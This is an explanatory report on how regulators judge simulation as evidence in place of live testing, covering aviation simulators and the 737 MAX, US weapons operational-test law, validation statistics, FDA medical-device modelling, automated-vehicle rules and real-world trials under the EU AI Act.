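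Where flight data are missing, the FAA's 2016 simulator standards accept a stall model built partly from wind-tunnel results and calculation, provided that a pilot who knows how the aircraft stalls judges it realistic. The FAA revised the standards so that US airlines could teach recovery from full stalls, which it required them to do by March 2019. Congress had ordered better training after two crashes in 2009. In February, the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, pulled the nose up when the stall warning sounded, and 50 people died. In June, an Air France crew held a stalled Airbus nose-up until it hit the Atlantic, killing 228.

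Expert approval is weaker evidence than a measured comparison, but it is probably good enough for teaching crews to push the nose down promptly, which is the right response even if the simulated aircraft shakes or rolls too little. The same model would be a poor basis for predicting how much height a real crew would lose.

Simulator tests can also leave out the conditions that make a failure hard to handle, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. Boeing had tested an unwanted MCAS movement in an engineering simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that those tests left out the sensor fault that could cause it. Boeing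 had assumed that crews would recognise the movement and correct it within seconds, which was easy for the test pilots because they never faced the alarms and conflicting instrument readings that came with the fault.

The training simulators also had a software error, which Boeing acknowledged correcting in May 2019. According to press reports, the simulators had not reproduced how hard it is at high speed to turn the manual trim wheel, a backup for controlling the aircraft's pitch. The crew of the second aircraft had tried to turn that wheel and could not move it.

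Most MAX pilots had not used a MAX simulator, because the FAA had accepted a short computer course for pilots who already flew the older 737. Boeing had a financial reason to want that decision, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In November 2020, after flight tests of the corrected software, the FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service and made simulator training compulsory. Its earlier acceptance of the computer course did not mean the course was adequate.

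### The operational-test law

US law is much stricter about major weapons. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapons programme cannot go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed its initial operational test. An assessment based "exclusively" on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as that test. Congress passed the provision in 1989, and it was still in the U.S. Code in November 2026. The National Research Council panel strongly endorsed it.

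The law does not allow simulation to replace live testing entirely, but it allows partial replacement, as with the F-35's simulated missions. It requires the test office to report whether the weapon is effective, but it does not require the weapon to pass. The Pentagon may also put a weapon into use before the decision on full production, but the test office must then report "as soon as practicable". The law's firmest protection may be its ban on the contractor's employees helping to run the test, because it keeps the people with the most to lose away from the results.

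In a March 2016 memo reported by Inside Defense, the test office's director, Michael Gilmore, wrote that some scenarios, such as an attack on a heavily defended area, "cannot be created using live testing". He wanted simulated data to be as well understood and as trusted as any other test data. The office's chief scientist, Werner (2023), wrote in *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E* that environmental, financial, safety, secrecy and ethical constraints make comprehensive live testing impossible for new systems that link land, sea, air, space and cyber forces. The paper gives Werner's own views, not official policy.

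Werner cites two precedents to justify going beyond the live data. NASA tests small models of aircraft in a wind tunnel and uses a fluid-dynamics program to scale the results up to full size, then checks the predictions when the real aircraft flies. The nuclear laboratories certify warheads with models checked against old explosions. Both depend on established physics, and the NASA example ends with a live test. Neither includes an enemy who changes tactics or soldiers who misuse the equipment, so they support models of a missile's flight much better than models of a whole battle. Werner accepts that combat may prove the models wrong and wants the Pentagon to be ready to correct them quickly, which would make the first battle the live test, as it was for the Mark 14 torpedo.

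The statute is consistent with what the officials said. The F-35's testers needed both simulated battles and real flights, and Congress has in effect required at least some evidence from real flights.

### Cuts to the office that judges the tests

A legal requirement for testing is less effective if few people are available to check the tests. Congress created the test office in 1983 after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam, according to a letter from critics in Congress (U.S. Senate, 2026).

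*Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a Department of Defense memo of 27 May 2025, cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. The stated reasons were that the office did redundant work that the law did not require, which slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. In their letter, the critics complain that the department had still provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

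GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Staff at the testing office told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months. The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173. GAO's breakdown of authorised civilian posts adds up to 89 before the memo, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026, though the letter starts from a higher figure of 126. The partial recovery suggests that even the department considered 30 too few.

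These staff have a personal stake in the cuts, and GAO did not identify a weapon that failed because of them, though such harm would take years to appear. But the cuts come at a bad time for anyone who wants to rely more on simulation, because judging a simulator requires specialists and access to live data.

Outsiders can also check less than before, because on 30 July 2026 the Pentagon removed 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports from its public website (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports and identify American weaknesses. That risk is real, but removing the reports also hides how well simulated results have matched live ones.

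### How a simulation earns approval

A simulation must go through verification, validation and accreditation before it can serve as evidence in a US operational test. Verification checks that the program does what its designers specified. A missile model may solve its equations correctly and still fail validation because the equations are wrong for that missile. The fullest public explanation is McGinnity's *The Importance of M&S in Operational Testing* (2016), a briefing from a research institute that advised the test office.

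The process starts with the intended use. The US Navy, for example, has a facility that connects a real torpedo's guidance section to a simulated ocean. The simulation cannot reproduce the full complexity of the sea, so it can predict hits only to a limited extent. Testers can still use it to find which of dozens of factors matter most, and they then use their expensive live shots to test those.

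Next, testers compare the model with live results under each condition. McGinnity warns against averaging the errors, because positive and negative errors can cancel out. In one example, the live and simulated results differ by 6, −3, −6 and 3. The average difference is zero, although the predictions are off by an average of 4.5 in one direction or the other.

Live shots are often so few that testers have only one for each condition. They can then run the simulation many times under that condition and find p, the share of simulated results at least as extreme as the live one. A method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher combines the conditions:

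X = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If the simulator is right, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Suppose four live missile shots each miss by a distance that only 10 percent of simulated shots match or exceed. No single shot is strong evidence against the simulator, but together they give X ≈ 18.4, and a correct simulator would produce a value that high less than 2 percent of the time.

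Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. The calculation assumes that the simulator is right until the data show otherwise, so a bad simulator is more likely to pass if the programme fires very few live shots. Testers therefore have to state how large an error their comparison could have missed.

Finally, an official accredits the simulation for a stated use and range of conditions. If part of that range lacks live data, McGinnity gives testers three choices: leave the model out, collect the data, or attach a clear warning to the results. McGinnity also denies that an accredited simulation can replace live trials one for one.

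### A worked example from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses similar reasoning for devices such as implants. Its recommendations, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), cover models based on physics or other known mechanisms. Lenz (2022), writing under the same title, describes the nine-step procedure in the draft recommendations and quotes the FDA's complaint that companies "often lack a clear rationale" for trusting their models.

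A company that makes stents, the small mesh tubes that hold arteries open, may want to know whether a new stent will crack during ten years of heartbeats, or about 400 million cycles. The company first has to define how it will use a computer model to answer this. It could use the model to find which of 20 sizes undergoes the most strain, then flex that size 400 million times in a laboratory, or it could skip the laboratory test and rely on the model alone.

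The company then rates the model's risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. A cracked stent can block an artery, so the consequence is serious whether or not a laboratory test follows. But the model has more influence without that test, so the company needs stronger evidence for it. The company should set its accuracy targets before collecting that evidence.

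Suppose the model predicts that a heartbeat strains the stent to 60 percent of the level that causes cracks. Bench measurements show that the model can be 10 percent too low, and differences between patients' arteries can add another 20 percent:

60% × 1.1 × 1.2 ≈ 79%

That leaves a margin. If the prediction were 80 percent, the same calculation would give about 106 percent, and the company could not claim that the stent is safe.

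The company also has to argue that the bench measurements apply to patients. A rubber tube does not scar or harden as an artery does, so a model can match every bench test and still be wrong about what happens in the body. For a new kind of implant, the FDA usually still expects a clinical trial, and modelling mostly reduces the work that comes before it.

The FDA guidance does not cover standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. Reviewers can check each equation in a physics model and ask where it stops applying, but they cannot do this with a video generator that has learned to imitate the world.

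### Rules for automated vehicles

Regulators of driverless vehicles ask for several kinds of evidence. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide framework for such vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers have to combine virtual, track and road tests, according to the summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). They present the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and must keep monitoring and reporting after release.

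Simulation counts only if the manufacturer can show that its tools are credible. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, adds that authorities would judge the simulation evidence themselves and could demand audits, demonstrations or further tests. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes the rules as relying more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits automated driving, because traffic varies endlessly and a manufacturer could tune its software to a fixed list of tests. It also depends heavily on the skill of each country's officials. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but expects the "true test" to come from operational experience.

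The framework consists of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as those of the EU, and a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and China would have to turn into national law. In June the trade site Autonomous Vehicle International predicted entry into force in about a month, but new UN Regulations normally take effect only after a six-month period for objections, which would mean around January 2027.

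The EU already had its own rules in Regulation 2022/1426. A manufacturer has to document its safety management, test the vehicle in a range of traffic scenarios, and report on its safety in service. Authorities assess the credibility of any simulation and check the vehicle on a track and on public roads. The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death in ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing that directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years of continuous driving by 1,000 cars. No approval test could run for anywhere near that long, so the track and road tests can only check the manufacturer's wider argument that the vehicle is safe.

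The EU's 2022 rules limited how quickly such vehicles could spread by allowing approval only in small series, of up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In March 2026 the European Union (2026) added technical rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, and a separate measure allows EU approval of those systems in unlimited series. Car parks are a sensible place to begin because speeds are low and a car that cannot handle a situation can stop. Waymo built its much longer record in the United States without a comparable federal approval before release.

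### Live trials under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats live tests mainly as a risk to the people involved. It exempts most testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. *Article 60* of the Act sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, on real people.

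The developer needs a written plan and approval from a national authority. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, that normally counts as approval. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* reprints the provision that generally requires participants to give informed consent. A trial can last six months and be extended once for another six, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. For instance, a company could let software rank job applicants if it can discard the ranking afterwards.

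*Article 60a* of the EU AI Act, added by a 2026 amendment, lets member states allow real-world trials of AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft. It keeps most of Article 60's conditions but omits the one about reversing decisions, which is understandable because a collision can't be reversed. It requires a testing plan agreed with the authorities and a high level of protection for health and safety.

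These articles permit live trials but do not require them. Developers must test high-risk AI systems before release against measures they have defined in advance, but they could use simulated tests alone, provided that they meet the act's other requirements and monitor the systems in use. Simulation could therefore legally replace live testing entirely for software that screens job applicants, whereas US law forbids this for a major weapon.

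The new provisions on real-world testing have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The same package of amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

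Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists a single finished standard for high-risk systems, on how companies manage quality. The rest are still in preparation, so developers have no agreed European measure of how closely a simulated test of an AI system must match its real use.
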